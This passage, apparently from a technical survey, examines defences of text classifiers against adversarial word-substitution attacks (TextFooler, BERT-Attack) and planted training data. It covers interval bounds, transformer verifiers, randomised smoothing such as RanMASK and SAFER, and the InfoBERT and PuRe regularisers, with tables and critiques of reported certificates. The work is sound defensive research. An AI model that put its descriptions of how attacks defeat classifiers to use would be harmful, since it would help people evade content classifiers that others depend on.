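$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{found}}), y\big) \;\leq\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \;\leq\; u^{\text{final}}(x, y, \theta).$$

In the example with weights (2, −3) and a bias of 3, a search that tried only the original word would find a loss of 0.02. The substitute gives the true worst loss, 0.31, and the IBP bound is 2.13.

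When a search misses the worst variant, the model can still misclassify it even though the training loss is low, as happened with HotFlip and typos. When a bound is too high, training instead makes the model robust to points such as (2, 0), which no text can produce. That probably accounts for part of the lost clean accuracy, since keeping the intervals narrow removes useful distinctions from the network.

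The left-hand inequality assumes that the search stays within real texts. A search over a continuous region, such as the convex hull in ASCC, can find a point worse than any real text. Its result may therefore overestimate the worst case over the perturbation set, though not over the hull.

Bounding is also fairly fast. One pass through the training data takes two to four times as long with IBP as with ordinary training. Jia and colleagues say they left adversarial training out of their comparison because running an attack at every step would have been too slow. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

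### Measuring a finished network

Goyal and colleagues also list verifiers under certification, though these do no training themselves. They take a trained network and calculate how far someone could move a word's embedding without changing the prediction. They typically guess a radius around the embedding, check whether the correct label's lowest possible score within it still beats the other labels' highest possible scores, and adjust the radius until they find the largest one that passes. *POPQORN* (2019) does this for recurrent networks, including LSTMs.

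Verification doesn't change how robust a network is. A tighter verifier may certify a larger radius, but only because it measures robustness more accurately. The label "certified" can therefore mean either that the defender trained the model to resist substitutions or only that someone measured how well it resists them. Like RobEn, verifiers fall outside the survey's own definition of certification because they don't train the model to provide a bound.

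*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. Self-attention is hard to bound because it multiplies varying quantities together and because each position's output depends on every word in the text. The method bounds each neuron by two linear functions of the altered embeddings, whereas IBP uses two fixed numbers. Like the zonotopes in Cert-RNN, these functions preserve some information about how neurons vary together, which IBP's separate intervals lose.

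For a product $xy$ with $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, Shi and colleagues use the bounds

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\leq\; xy \;\leq\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y .$$

The lower bound follows from $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \geq 0$ and the upper bound from $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \geq 0$. The resulting radii were much larger than those from plain IBP. They also matched the importance of words in sentiment analysis, which suggests that the calculation reflects the model's actual behaviour.

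DeepT, another verifier for transformers, uses a form of zonotope instead. According to Goyal and colleagues, it works well on longer sentences and certifies radii 28 times as large as those of existing methods.

### How far bounds reach into transformers

Certified training with plain IBP has not scaled to models like BERT, mainly because of their depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for IBP with BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with each added layer. If each layer made them three times too wide, as in the small example, twelve layers would make them 531,441 times too wide. Li and colleagues' comparison does include a version of bound propagation for transformers, so the approach is not limited to convolutional and recurrent networks.

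Verification has advanced further, though only on small models. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that a product has a second valid upper bound, $l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, the bound from 2020 reduces to $xy \leq x$ and the second to $xy \leq y$. At $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.1$, the product is 0.09, and the second bound, 0.1, is much tighter than the first, 0.9. If the values are swapped, the first bound is tighter. Taking the smaller of the two everywhere would be best, but the result is no longer linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially through the network.

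Their method, BuFFeT, uses a weighted average of the two bounds, which is linear and still valid. One version chooses one bound or the other by a simple rule. A slower version adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the verifier certifies the prediction or the search reaches its step limit. They tested both versions on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. The results were close to those of Shi and colleagues with one layer, but the slower version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT.

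In these tests the attacker could change only one word per text, so the certificates don't cover attacks like TextFooler, which change several. Liu and colleagues measure the radius and the running time but not how many real synonyms fall within the radius, which someone protecting a review classifier would want to know. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

Other recent work tries to avoid propagating intervals through every layer. Bouri and colleagues limit how much the model's gradients can vary when the input changes. They present this as a response to the need for certified methods that scale better. For large language models, *CluCERT* (2025) derives its certificate from votes over random variants of the text, without computing bounds on the layers.

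### Certificates against planted training data

Goyal and colleagues also classify as certification a method that addresses a different threat, planted training examples. The defender removes outliers before training, and the certificate gives an upper limit on the test loss that any set of planted examples could cause despite this filter. The method in the survey applies to a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than a neural network, and to an attacker who can add a fixed proportion of examples. If the limit is 3%, the attacker could add 30 examples to 1,000 training reviews.

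This certificate covers the trained model's loss across the test data, while an IBP certificate covers one prediction on one text, so neither can replace the other. If planted reviews cause a classifier to label every review that mentions a certain film as positive, IBP may correctly prove that no synonym substitution changes the positive label on a review that pans the film. A limit on the damage from planted data also does not cover substitutions in a review submitted later.

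## Voting over random copies: SAFER, DNE, RanMASK and Randomized Substitution and Vote

Randomised smoothing can certify models as deep as BERT because it doesn't have to pass bounds through their layers. It runs the classifier on many random variants of a text and returns the most frequent label. Methods for text usually make the variants by hiding random words or replacing them with synonyms.

If $f$ is the original classifier and $Z$ a random variant of the text $x$, the smoothed classifier $g$ is

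$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = P\big(f(Z) = c\big).$$

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give an example in which an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The defender makes five copies of the altered sentence, each with two words hidden. The classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the vote gives the right answer. Zeng and colleagues found that hiding a few words of an adversarial example often restores the correct label.

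### When a vote amounts to a proof

Suppose the defender could make copies of the original text $x$ and of an altered text $x'$ in pairs, with the same random choices for both. The classifier gives identical copies the same label. If the two copies in a pair differ with probability at most $\Delta$, then no label's share of the vote can differ by more than $\Delta$ between the two texts:

$$|p_c(x) - p_c(x')| \leq \Delta .$$

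A label with a share above $0.5 + \Delta$ on the original text therefore keeps its majority on the altered text. If this holds for every text in the perturbation set, the defender has a certificate. The only remaining step is to calculate $\Delta$.

In RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, this is a matter of counting. RanMASK keeps $k$ of a text's $h$ words visible and replaces the rest with the marker for a missing word that BERT knows from its pre-training. The attacker may change up to $d$ words. Both copies in a pair show the same positions, so they are identical whenever none of the visible words is a changed one. This gives

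$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}} .$$

If each random copy of a 20-word text leaves two words visible, there are $\binom{20}{2} = 190$ ways to choose them. If an attacker changes three words, $\binom{17}{2} = 136$ of those choices avoid every changed word. A random copy is therefore unaffected with probability 136/190, or about 0.716, and $\Delta$ is 0.284. The correct label needs a vote share above 0.784.

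The calculation is the same whether the attacker replaces the three words with synonyms, misspellings or unrelated words, so RanMASK needs no synonym list. However, the calculation cautiously assumes that any copy with even one changed word could be misclassified. In practice an attack often needs several of its changes at once, and a copy with two visible words can't show all three. Zeng and colleagues use this point to explain why masking works well against real attacks, but the certificate has to allow for the rare text in which a single changed word is enough.

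Very short texts can't get a certificate this way. If a text has two words and one is left visible, changing a single word gives $\Delta = 0.5$, so a label would need a share above 1, which is impossible.

### Estimating the share from a sample

The 20-word text has only 190 possible copies, so a defender could classify all of them. A news text of 43 words with four visible has 123,410. Zeng and colleagues therefore classify a random sample and use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put a lower limit on a probability. If $n_c$ of $n$ copies receive label $c$, the limit is

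$$\underline{p_c} = \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha;\; n_c,\; n - n_c + 1),$$

the $\alpha$-quantile of a beta distribution. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which means that the true share lies above the limit with at least 95% confidence.

If 4,000 of 5,000 copies receive the correct label, the lower limit is about 0.790, which is above 0.784, so the 20-word text is certified. If 80 of 100 copies do, the observed share is the same, but the lower limit is only about 0.72 and the text is not certified. In the experiments, certifying one text required classifying 1,000 copies to find the winning label and 5,000 more to estimate its share, far more than the two passes that interval bound propagation needs.

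A smoothing certificate is slightly weaker than one from interval bounds. There is a small risk that it is wrong because the sampled copies were unrepresentative. It also applies to the vote over all possible copies, while a deployed system votes over a limited number and could occasionally return a different label.

### The tighter bound and its weak point

The conservative rule assumes that the correct label loses every copy in which a changed word is visible. But the classifier may have mislabelled some of those copies before the attack, and the label can't lose votes that it never had. Let $\beta$ be the share of these copies that the classifier labels $c$ in the original text. Zeng and colleagues prove that

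$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \leq \beta\Delta,$$

so a certificate requires only $\underline{p_c} - \beta\Delta > 0.5$. They then replace $\beta$ with the overall share $p_c(x)$, because the two were almost equal in their experiments. In the 20-word example, ignoring sampling error, the required share falls from 0.784 to $0.5/0.716$, or about 0.70.

The inequality is sound, but replacing $\beta$ with $p_c(x)$ is not safe. Zeng and colleagues measured $\beta$ for randomly chosen positions. Averaged over all choices of positions, $\beta$ equals $p_c(x)$ exactly, since every set of visible words is equally likely to include a changed one. But an attacker picks the words that matter most, and for those $\beta$ can be much higher.

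Suppose three of a review's 20 words express its sentiment. The classifier is right on every copy that shows at least one of them and on 65% of the other copies. The correct label then has a share of $0.284 + 0.716 \times 0.65$, or 0.75, which passes the tighter test. If the attacker changes those three words and the classifier is wrong on every copy that shows a changed word, the share falls to 0.47. With only two possible labels, the wrong one wins the vote even though the review was certified. The conservative rule would not have certified it.

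### How many changed words RanMASK covers

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa on AG News (news texts sorted by topic) and SST-2 (short film reviews). They report median certified robustness, the largest number of changed words for which at least half the texts have a certificate, counting misclassified texts as failures.

| Words hidden | AG News, clean accuracy (%) | AG News, reported median | SST-2, clean accuracy (%) | SST-2, reported median |
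|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

Hiding more words makes a copy less likely to contain one the attacker changed, but it also leaves the classifier fewer words to base its prediction on. A few words are often enough to recognise the topic of a news story. The sentiment of a short review, however, may depend on one word, such as "love", and hiding 90% of the words removes it from most copies.

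RanMASK's reported medians are probably one too high. When 40% of the words are hidden, a changed word is visible in about 60% of the copies. A certificate has to assume that all of those copies could be misclassified, which would be enough to lose the vote, so it can't cover even one change. Yet the table lists a median of 1 at that setting. The likely reason is that the procedure raises the number of changes until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. If so, the headline results of five words on AG News and two on SST-2 should be four and one.

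The hiding rate also limits how many changed words a certificate can cover. With 90% of the words hidden, a copy of a long text hides all the changed words with a probability of about $0.9^6$, or 0.53, if there are six of them. With seven, the probability falls below one half, to 0.48. Even a classifier that is right on every copy can therefore be certified for at most six changed words. BERT-Attack exceeded that limit, changing nine or ten words in an average IMDB review.

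### RanMASK under attack

The next table gives accuracy on AG News in per cent, again with RoBERTa. The DeepWordBug attack edits characters. Clean accuracy comes from the TextFooler runs.

| Defence | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 15.8 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.9 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 44.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.3 | 23.7 | 39.1 | 49.7 |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.2 | 55.1 | 41.1 | 57.5 |

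RanMASK does best under all three attacks and loses less than three points on clean text. Its advantage over augmentation is large under TextFooler but only two points under BERT-Attack. These figures are for voting, which can also mislead an attacker's search.

Zeng and colleagues hid far fewer words on the other datasets, 30% on SST-2 and IMDB and 15% on SNLI. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 0.5% to 18.0% on IMDB and from 3.9% to 21.5% on SNLI. With so few words hidden, a changed word is visible in most copies, so the versions they attacked can't be certified against even a one-word change. The evidence for these versions is therefore only empirical, even though RanMASK is a certified method.

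The SST-2 experiments also depart from the theory. Hiding words uniformly at random raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.4% to 12.9%. Zeng and colleagues then used a language model to hide improbable words more often, because an attacker's substitutes tend to fit their context less well, and accuracy rose to 23.4%. But the counting argument no longer applies, because it assumes that every set of visible positions is equally likely, and the chance of hiding a word now depends on the text, which the attacker controls.

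### SAFER: overlapping sets of synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had earlier used random synonyms instead of masks. Its illustration turns "An old story for young girls" into copies such as "An aged tale for boyish ladies" and "An oldish epic for youthful girls". The copies needn't be good paraphrases as long as the classifier labels enough of them correctly.

SAFER uses two lists for each word $x$. The synonym set $S_x$ contains the substitutes that the attacker may use, and $P_x$ contains the words from which the defender draws random replacements with equal probability. When an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", the defender draws from $P_{\text{movie}}$ instead of $P_{\text{film}}$. If both are {film, movie, picture, flick}, the random copies have the same distribution as before and the attack achieves nothing. If $P_{\text{movie}}$ has "show" in place of "flick", three quarters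 of the draws can still match those from $P_{\text{film}}$.

Ye and colleagues measure the smallest overlap that an attacker can bring about at each word,

$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|},$$

assuming that a word and its synonyms have lists of equal length. If the attacker may change $R$ words, the bound on the change in any label's share uses the $R$ smallest overlaps in the text:

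$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{x_{i_j}} .$$

This $q_X$ has the same role as $\Delta$ in RanMASK. The correct label can lose up to $q_X$ of the vote and its nearest rival can gain as much, so SAFER certifies a text if the correct label leads by more than $2q_X$. With two labels, that again means a share above $0.5 + q_X$. For two replaceable words with overlaps of 0.75 and 0.9, $q_X$ is $1 - 0.675$, or 0.325. A vote of 85% to 15% gives a lead of 0.70, just above the required 0.65. As with RanMASK, the defender estimates the shares from a sample and uses a statistical test to control the risk of wrongly certifying a text. Ye and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound is possible using only the vote shares of the two leading labels.

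The product shrinks quickly in long texts. A hundred words with overlaps of 0.99 give a product of 0.37, which makes $q_X$ 0.63 and rules out any certificate. Film reviews are longer than that, so most lists have to match completely. SAFER makes many of them match by grouping words that are linked through chains of synonyms. In a group of fewer than 100 words, every word gets the whole group as its list. In a larger group, each word gets its 100 nearest neighbours within the group. SEM also merges words along such chains, but it gives them one fixed code, whereas SAFER gives them the same random distribution.

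The maximum list length, $K$, controls the balance between clean and certified accuracy, as the results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

| $K$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

With longer lists, more words share the same list, and the gap between the two accuracies shrinks from 23 points to 2. But the random copies also differ more in meaning from the original, so the classifier gets more of them wrong.

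Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word that has a synonym. On IMDB, a convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 81.2% with SAFER and 79.7% with the interval training of Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues reported a lower figure for their method, 74.2%, probably because the synonym lists differ. On Amazon product reviews the scores were 24.9% and 14.0%, so neither method certified more than about a quarter of the reviews.

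SAFER's main advantage is that it also works with BERT, where it reached 87.4% certified accuracy on IMDB. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under attack by TextFooler. The certified figure applies only to attackers restricted to SAFER's synonym sets, and standard TextFooler can use words outside them.

Ye and colleagues suggest adding the unknown-word marker to every word's synonym set to handle attackers who use words outside the lists. RanMASK goes much further and replaces most words with a marker. Zeng and colleagues compared RanMASK with SAFER on AG News. When they averaged the model's scores over the copies, RanMASK kept 47.3% accuracy under TextFooler and SAFER kept 26.1%, even though SAFER used TextFooler's own synonym table. When they counted votes instead, SAFER had the higher accuracy.

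### DNE: random mixtures of synonyms

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), by Zhou and colleagues, draws its random copies from embedding space. For each word, it picks a random point in the convex hull of the word and its synonyms by taking a weighted average of their embeddings. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to one. In the earlier example, with "totally" at (0, 0), "fully" at (3, 0) and "utterly" at (0, 1), weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the point (0.9, 0.1). Goyal and colleagues call the resulting sequence of points, one for each word, a virtual sentence.

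DNE trains on these sentences, and during training a gradient search also moves the points in directions that raise the loss. ASCC similarly starts its search from the weights. Unlike ASCC, DNE also uses mixtures after training. It draws several at random for each submitted text and combines the model's predictions on them.

DNE has no certificate. A certificate would require a limit on how much the distribution of mixtures shifts when an attacker replaces a word. In SAFER, the overlap between lists provides this limit. Zeng and colleagues therefore class DNE as having only empirical support. DNE also needs access to the embedding layer, because a mixture of words can't be entered as text. SAFER and RanMASK can work with a classifier that accepts text and returns a label, although both do better if the defender trains the classifier on random copies.

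### Using the vote as an alarm

Randomized Substitution and Vote, the detector that did better than FGWS against an attacker who could query it, makes much the same random copies as SAFER but uses the vote differently:

1. Classify the text as submitted and note the label.
2. Make several copies in which random words are replaced with synonyms.
3. Classify the copies and find the label with the most votes.
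4. Flag the text as adversarial if this label differs from the one in step 1.

A recurrent network labelled the altered review with "engineered circumstances" positive. If 18 of 25 random copies came out negative, the vote would contradict that label and the detector would flag the review. Like RanMASK, the method relies on the attack being fragile, since the attacker chose one particular combination of words and a random change is likely to break it. FGWS makes a similar comparison, but its substitutions aren't random.

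Randomized Substitution and Vote offers no certificate, because the voted label and the label of the input as received can agree and both be wrong. It can also flag an unattacked review near the boundary between labels if a few synonyms change the vote. Its copies could still support a certificate. A defender who returned the voted label and calculated how far the word lists overlap would have something very close to SAFER. Anyone running SAFER could also get a detector by comparing its vote with the label of the input as received, which takes one more prediction.

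### Certificates for insertions, deletions and reordering

RanMASK and SAFER compare texts position by position, so both assume that the altered text has as many words as the original. Their certificates don't cover adding a word near the beginning, which shifts every word after it. They also don't cover splitting "miserable" with a space, which RobEn couldn't handle either, because the split turns one word into two.

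Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend smoothing to four operations: substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words. They cite reordering attacks that lower BERT's accuracy by 15.4% on average, and in their own tests an attack that deletes words reduced accuracy by an average of 51.8%. Text-CRS pads every text with blanks to a fixed length and describes each operation as a change in the order of the positions, a change in the embeddings, or both. It uses a different kind of randomness for each:

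- For substitutions, a step-shaped distribution makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. Zhang and colleagues consider SAFER's equal probabilities unrealistic.
- For reordering, it shuffles positions at random.
- For insertions, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings.
- For deletions, it sets the embeddings of random words to zero.

Gaussian noise leads to a certificate that measures distance instead of counting words. If the two leading labels have shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard result from image recognition is that no shift of the input shorter than

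$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

changes the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 0.64. Whether that covers an actual word depends on how far the attacker's change moves the embeddings, so Zhang and colleagues relate their radii to the changes that real attacks make. They tested an LSTM and BERT on news, Amazon reviews and IMDB, and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five attacks, which they describe as a 64% improvement on earlier methods. The average mixes easy and hard operations, so it says little about any one of them. They also state that their certificate for insertions can serve for the other three operations, which would help a defender who doesn't know what an attacker will do.

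*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies edit distance, the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It removes random words instead of masking them, so the original positions of the remaining words are lost. On news articles averaging 385 words, with 90% of the words removed, its median certificate covered five edits at a clean accuracy of 93.2%. RanMASK, with 90% of the words masked, covered four substitutions at 92.1%. CERT-ED handles more kinds of change without losing accuracy, but five edits is still few for an article of that length.

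*MaskPure* (2024), a diffusion-based purifier, fills the hidden words back in before classification and also claims a certificate. On AG News, with 60% of the words hidden, it reported a median certificate of two changed words and 94.0% clean accuracy. RanMASK's reported median at that rate is also two, with 95.7% accuracy, so filling in the words brings no visible gain there. MaskPure's certification process is similar to that of Zeng and colleagues, and its figures seem to have the same fault. They include a median of one changed word with only 10% of the words hidden, even though that word would be visible in about nine copies out of ten.

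Smoothing has since spread to other tasks. *RobustMask* (2025) protects models that rank documents for a search query against attackers who edit a document to move it up the list. It scores many randomly masked copies of each document and builds a smoothed ranking from them, which avoids checking every possible edit. It follows the same reasoning as RanMASK, but a ranking certificate has to limit a document's position among its competitors, so its results aren't comparable with certified accuracy in classification.

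### One procedure in three categories

Goyal and colleagues put these methods in different parts of their scheme. Their section on interval bound propagation describes an unnamed "structure-free" method, which the reference list shows is SAFER. This placement is odd because SAFER never calculates an interval for any layer, and they say themselves that it overcomes the limits of interval bound propagation.

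| Method | Random copies | Use of the vote | Certificate | Category in Goyal and colleagues | Category in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Synonyms | Prediction | Yes | Certification, interval bound propagation | Certified, randomised smoothing |
| RanMASK | Hidden words | Prediction | Yes, if enough words are hidden | Certification, other convex optimisation | Certified, randomised smoothing |
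| DNE | Mixtures of synonyms' embeddings | Prediction | No | Perturbation identification | Empirical, region-based adversarial training |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | Synonyms | Detection | No | Perturbation identification | Not included |

Only Randomized Substitution and Vote clearly fits its category in the survey, because it identifies altered texts. RanMASK involves no convex optimisation. DNE never flags an input, and Goyal and colleagues call it a randomised smoothing method. They also classify Swenor and Kalita's defence for sentiment analysis as identification, but it works much like RanMASK without the proof. It alters copies of randomly selected sentences by replacing a word, dropping one or correcting the spelling, and then takes a majority vote.

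Li and colleagues' label for DNE is reasonable, since DNE trains on points in a region around each word, but it leaves out the vote that DNE takes afterwards. They record the vote only under a separate attribute, "ensemble-based". The vote matters to a developer who needs a fast filter, because it requires many predictions for every submitted comment.

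## Regularising the representation: InfoBERT and PuRe

Unlike voting, encoding and spelling correction, which change the text that reaches the classifier, InfoBERT and PuRe change the classifier's internal vectors. InfoBERT adds two terms to the training loss, while PuRe keeps the ordinary loss and inserts a fixed calculation between the language model and its final layer.

### InfoBERT: what a word's vector should contain

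*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds both terms from mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Suppose every review is a single word, and "good", "fine", "bad" and "poor" are equally common. If each word has its own vector, the vector carries 2 bits of information about the word and 1 bit about the label. If "good" shares a vector with "fine" and "bad" with "poor", the vector still carries 1 bit about the label but only 1 bit about the word. An attacker who swaps "good" for "fine" then changes neither the vector nor the prediction.

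The first term, the information bottleneck regulariser, favours shared vectors of this kind. For a text with words $X_1, \dots, X_n$, word vectors $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and label $Y$, training maximises

$$I(Y;T) - n\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;T_i).$$

The vectors should carry as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the text's exact words. With $\beta = 0.5$, separate vectors score $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$ in the one-word example, and shared vectors score $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Minimising the ordinary training loss already increases $I(Y;T)$, so the sum is the only new term.

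InfoBERT treats each word's vector as the centre of a cloud of random noise. Words with overlapping clouds are hard to tell apart, so their vectors carry less information. The penalty is roughly the average squared distance between word vectors, so training pulls the vectors together unless the label depends on the difference between the words. SEM also merges words, but it takes the groups from a synonym list.

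Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between $I(Y;T)$ on clean and on altered text. The bound falls as the vectors carry less information about their words, but it includes a constant that training cannot reduce. It also doesn't apply to any single prediction, so it isn't a certificate.

The second term, the anchored feature regulariser, makes the vector for the whole sentence, $Z$, depend more on stable words:

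1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each word's vector.
2. Sort the words by the length of this gradient.
3. Set aside the words with the longest gradients, which an attacker could exploit most easily, and those with the shortest, which are often punctuation or words like "the".
4. Increase the mutual information between $Z$ and the vectors of the remaining words, $T_{k_1}, \dots, T_{k_M}$.

Training adds this mutual information to the objective above, with a weight of $\alpha$:

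$$\alpha \sum_{m=1}^{M} I(Z;T_{k_m}).$$

For textual entailment, InfoBERT keeps the words whose gradient size falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles. In a ten-word text, these are the fifth to ninth words in order of increasing gradient. In a sentence pair about two women playing cards, the kept words included "Two" and "playing". Sentiment analysis might be harder, because the one word that expresses the opinion may have the largest gradient and so be excluded. The InfoBERT experiments cover only entailment and question answering.

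### InfoBERT with and without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues tested the two terms with ordinary training and with FreeLB. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Adversarial NLI is a collection of entailment problems that people wrote to fool such models. The SNLI columns use texts that TextFooler altered to fool an undefended model of the same type.

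| Training | Adversarial NLI, BERT | Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa | Altered SNLI, BERT | Altered SNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.5 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| InfoBERT's terms | 28.7 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 42.5 |
| FreeLB | 27.4 | 34.4 | 46.6 | 41.2 |
| Both | 28.2 | 36.2 | 50.8 | 43.4 |

On Adversarial NLI, InfoBERT's regularisation terms do slightly better than FreeLB, and combining the two brings no further gain. All the scores are low, given that guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

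The much larger gains on SNLI probably overstate the defence. Ordinary BERT scored 0.0% because TextFooler generated those texts to fool that very model, and a BERT model trained any other way might get some of them right. On texts altered to fool RoBERTa, ordinary BERT scored 44.9% and BERT with InfoBERT's terms scored 45.4%. In later tests for the PuRe paper, which attacked the defended models directly, InfoBERT kept 8.3% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2's short film reviews, against 6.3% for ordinary BERT.

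The results on inserted sentences are more encouraging. On Jia and Liang's altered paragraphs, InfoBERT's terms alone raised RoBERTa's F1 score from 72.9% to 78.5%, while FreeLB reached 76.3%. The score on unaltered paragraphs stayed at 93.5%. Few defences against substitutions and misspellings have evidence of this kind.

### PuRe: removing the dominant direction

PuRe, short for Purified Representation, changes how the model combines its token vectors. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the classifier processes a text as follows:

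1. Run the text through BERT and put the final vectors of its $n$ tokens into a matrix $X$, one row per token.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write $X$ as $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, with the largest $\sigma_i$ first. The direction $v_1$ is the one along which the token vectors extend furthest overall.
3. Subtract each vector's component in that direction:
$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top .$$
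4. Let the remaining vectors influence one another through a form of self-attention that has no trainable parameters, and average them into one vector for the text.
5. Pass this vector to the final layer, which assigns the label.

The developer fine-tunes the whole model in the usual way with these steps in place.

Suppose the text is "a dull film" and the final vectors are (3, 3) for "a", (0, 4) for "dull" and (5, 3) for "film". The dominant direction is $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which accounts for 85% of the vectors' total squared length.

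| Token | Vector | Part along $v_1$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| dull | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| film | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (1, −1) |

"A" disappears, while "dull" and "film" now point in opposite directions. Frequent words tend to lie along the dominant direction, so removing it should lose little information about the label. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that attackers exploit this direction, and that spreading vectors more evenly over all directions makes decisions more stable.

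If an attacker replaces "dull" with a word at (1, 5) and the other two vectors stay the same, the new vector is 1.41 away from the old one. The dominant direction changes slightly, and the new word's remainder is about (−1.9, 1.7), only 0.35 away from the original. The remainders of "a" and "film" move a little too, because PuRe subtracts the same direction from all three words.

### Results on eight datasets

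Wang and colleagues compared PuRe with nine other defences, using BERT-base as the main model. CR contains customer reviews, and SUBJ contains sentences that are either subjective or objective. MRPC tests paraphrase detection, and SICK tests entailment. On SIQA and CSQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense, they compared PuRe only with Flooding-X and ALS, which limit a model's confidence. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

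| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PuRe | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, best rival | TextFooler, PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 6.3 | 18.1 (ALS) | 30.4 |
| MR | 85.6 | 85.6 | 5.4 | 15.4 (ALS) | 25.9 |
| CR | 92.3 | 88.8 | 4.0 | 15.2 (TAVAT) | 37.2 |
| SUBJ | 97.4 | 96.8 | 25.3 | 50.3 (TAVAT) | 67.9 |
| MRPC | 84.4 | 82.2 | 2.3 | 22.0 (DNE) | 17.2 |
| SICK | 86.9 | 84.3 | 20.8 | 37.2 (PGD) | 38.7 |
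| SIQA | 61.5 | 59.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 (ALS) | 11.6 |
| CSQA | 57.2 | 56.0 | 3.3 | 4.8 (ALS) | 7.6 |

The first six datasets also have results for TextBugger and PWWS. PuRe came first in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack. DNE beat it twice on MRPC, but with a clean accuracy of only 73.0%. Training PuRe takes only 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB. Even so, TextFooler overturned two thirds of PuRe's correct answers on SST-2.

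PuRe's benefit depends on the language model. Under the TextFooler attack on SST-2, it raised the accuracy of DeBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, from 9.9% to 37.8%. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and brought that model no gain under the other two attacks.

Removing more directions helped Qwen2.5 somewhat. With three removed, its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 13.2% and its clean accuracy was 91.2%. Removing two more raised accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points, to 13.7%, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues report that BERT-like models lose clean accuracy sharply as soon as PuRe removes more than one direction. They explain this by drawing on earlier work, which found that one dimension dominated the similarity between sentences in BERT-like models, whereas three dimensions together did so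 in GPT-2.

### Where PuRe's robustness comes from

Removing the dominant direction explains only part of the gain in robustness. On SST-2, removal alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.3%, slightly less than FreeLB's 10.8%. The self-attention step alone raised it to 16.1%, and the two together raised it to 30.4%.

PuRe's robustness also depends on randomness. To save time, the method normally projects the token vectors onto a few random directions and estimates $v_1$ from the result. With an exact decomposition, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5% on SST-2. On MRPC it was only 3.9%, barely above ordinary BERT, and clean accuracy fell to 75.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that random estimates regularise the model and make it less predictable to an attacker. If unpredictability is the main reason, some of the measured robustness may come from confusing the attack's search,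 as with ADFAR's random synonyms.

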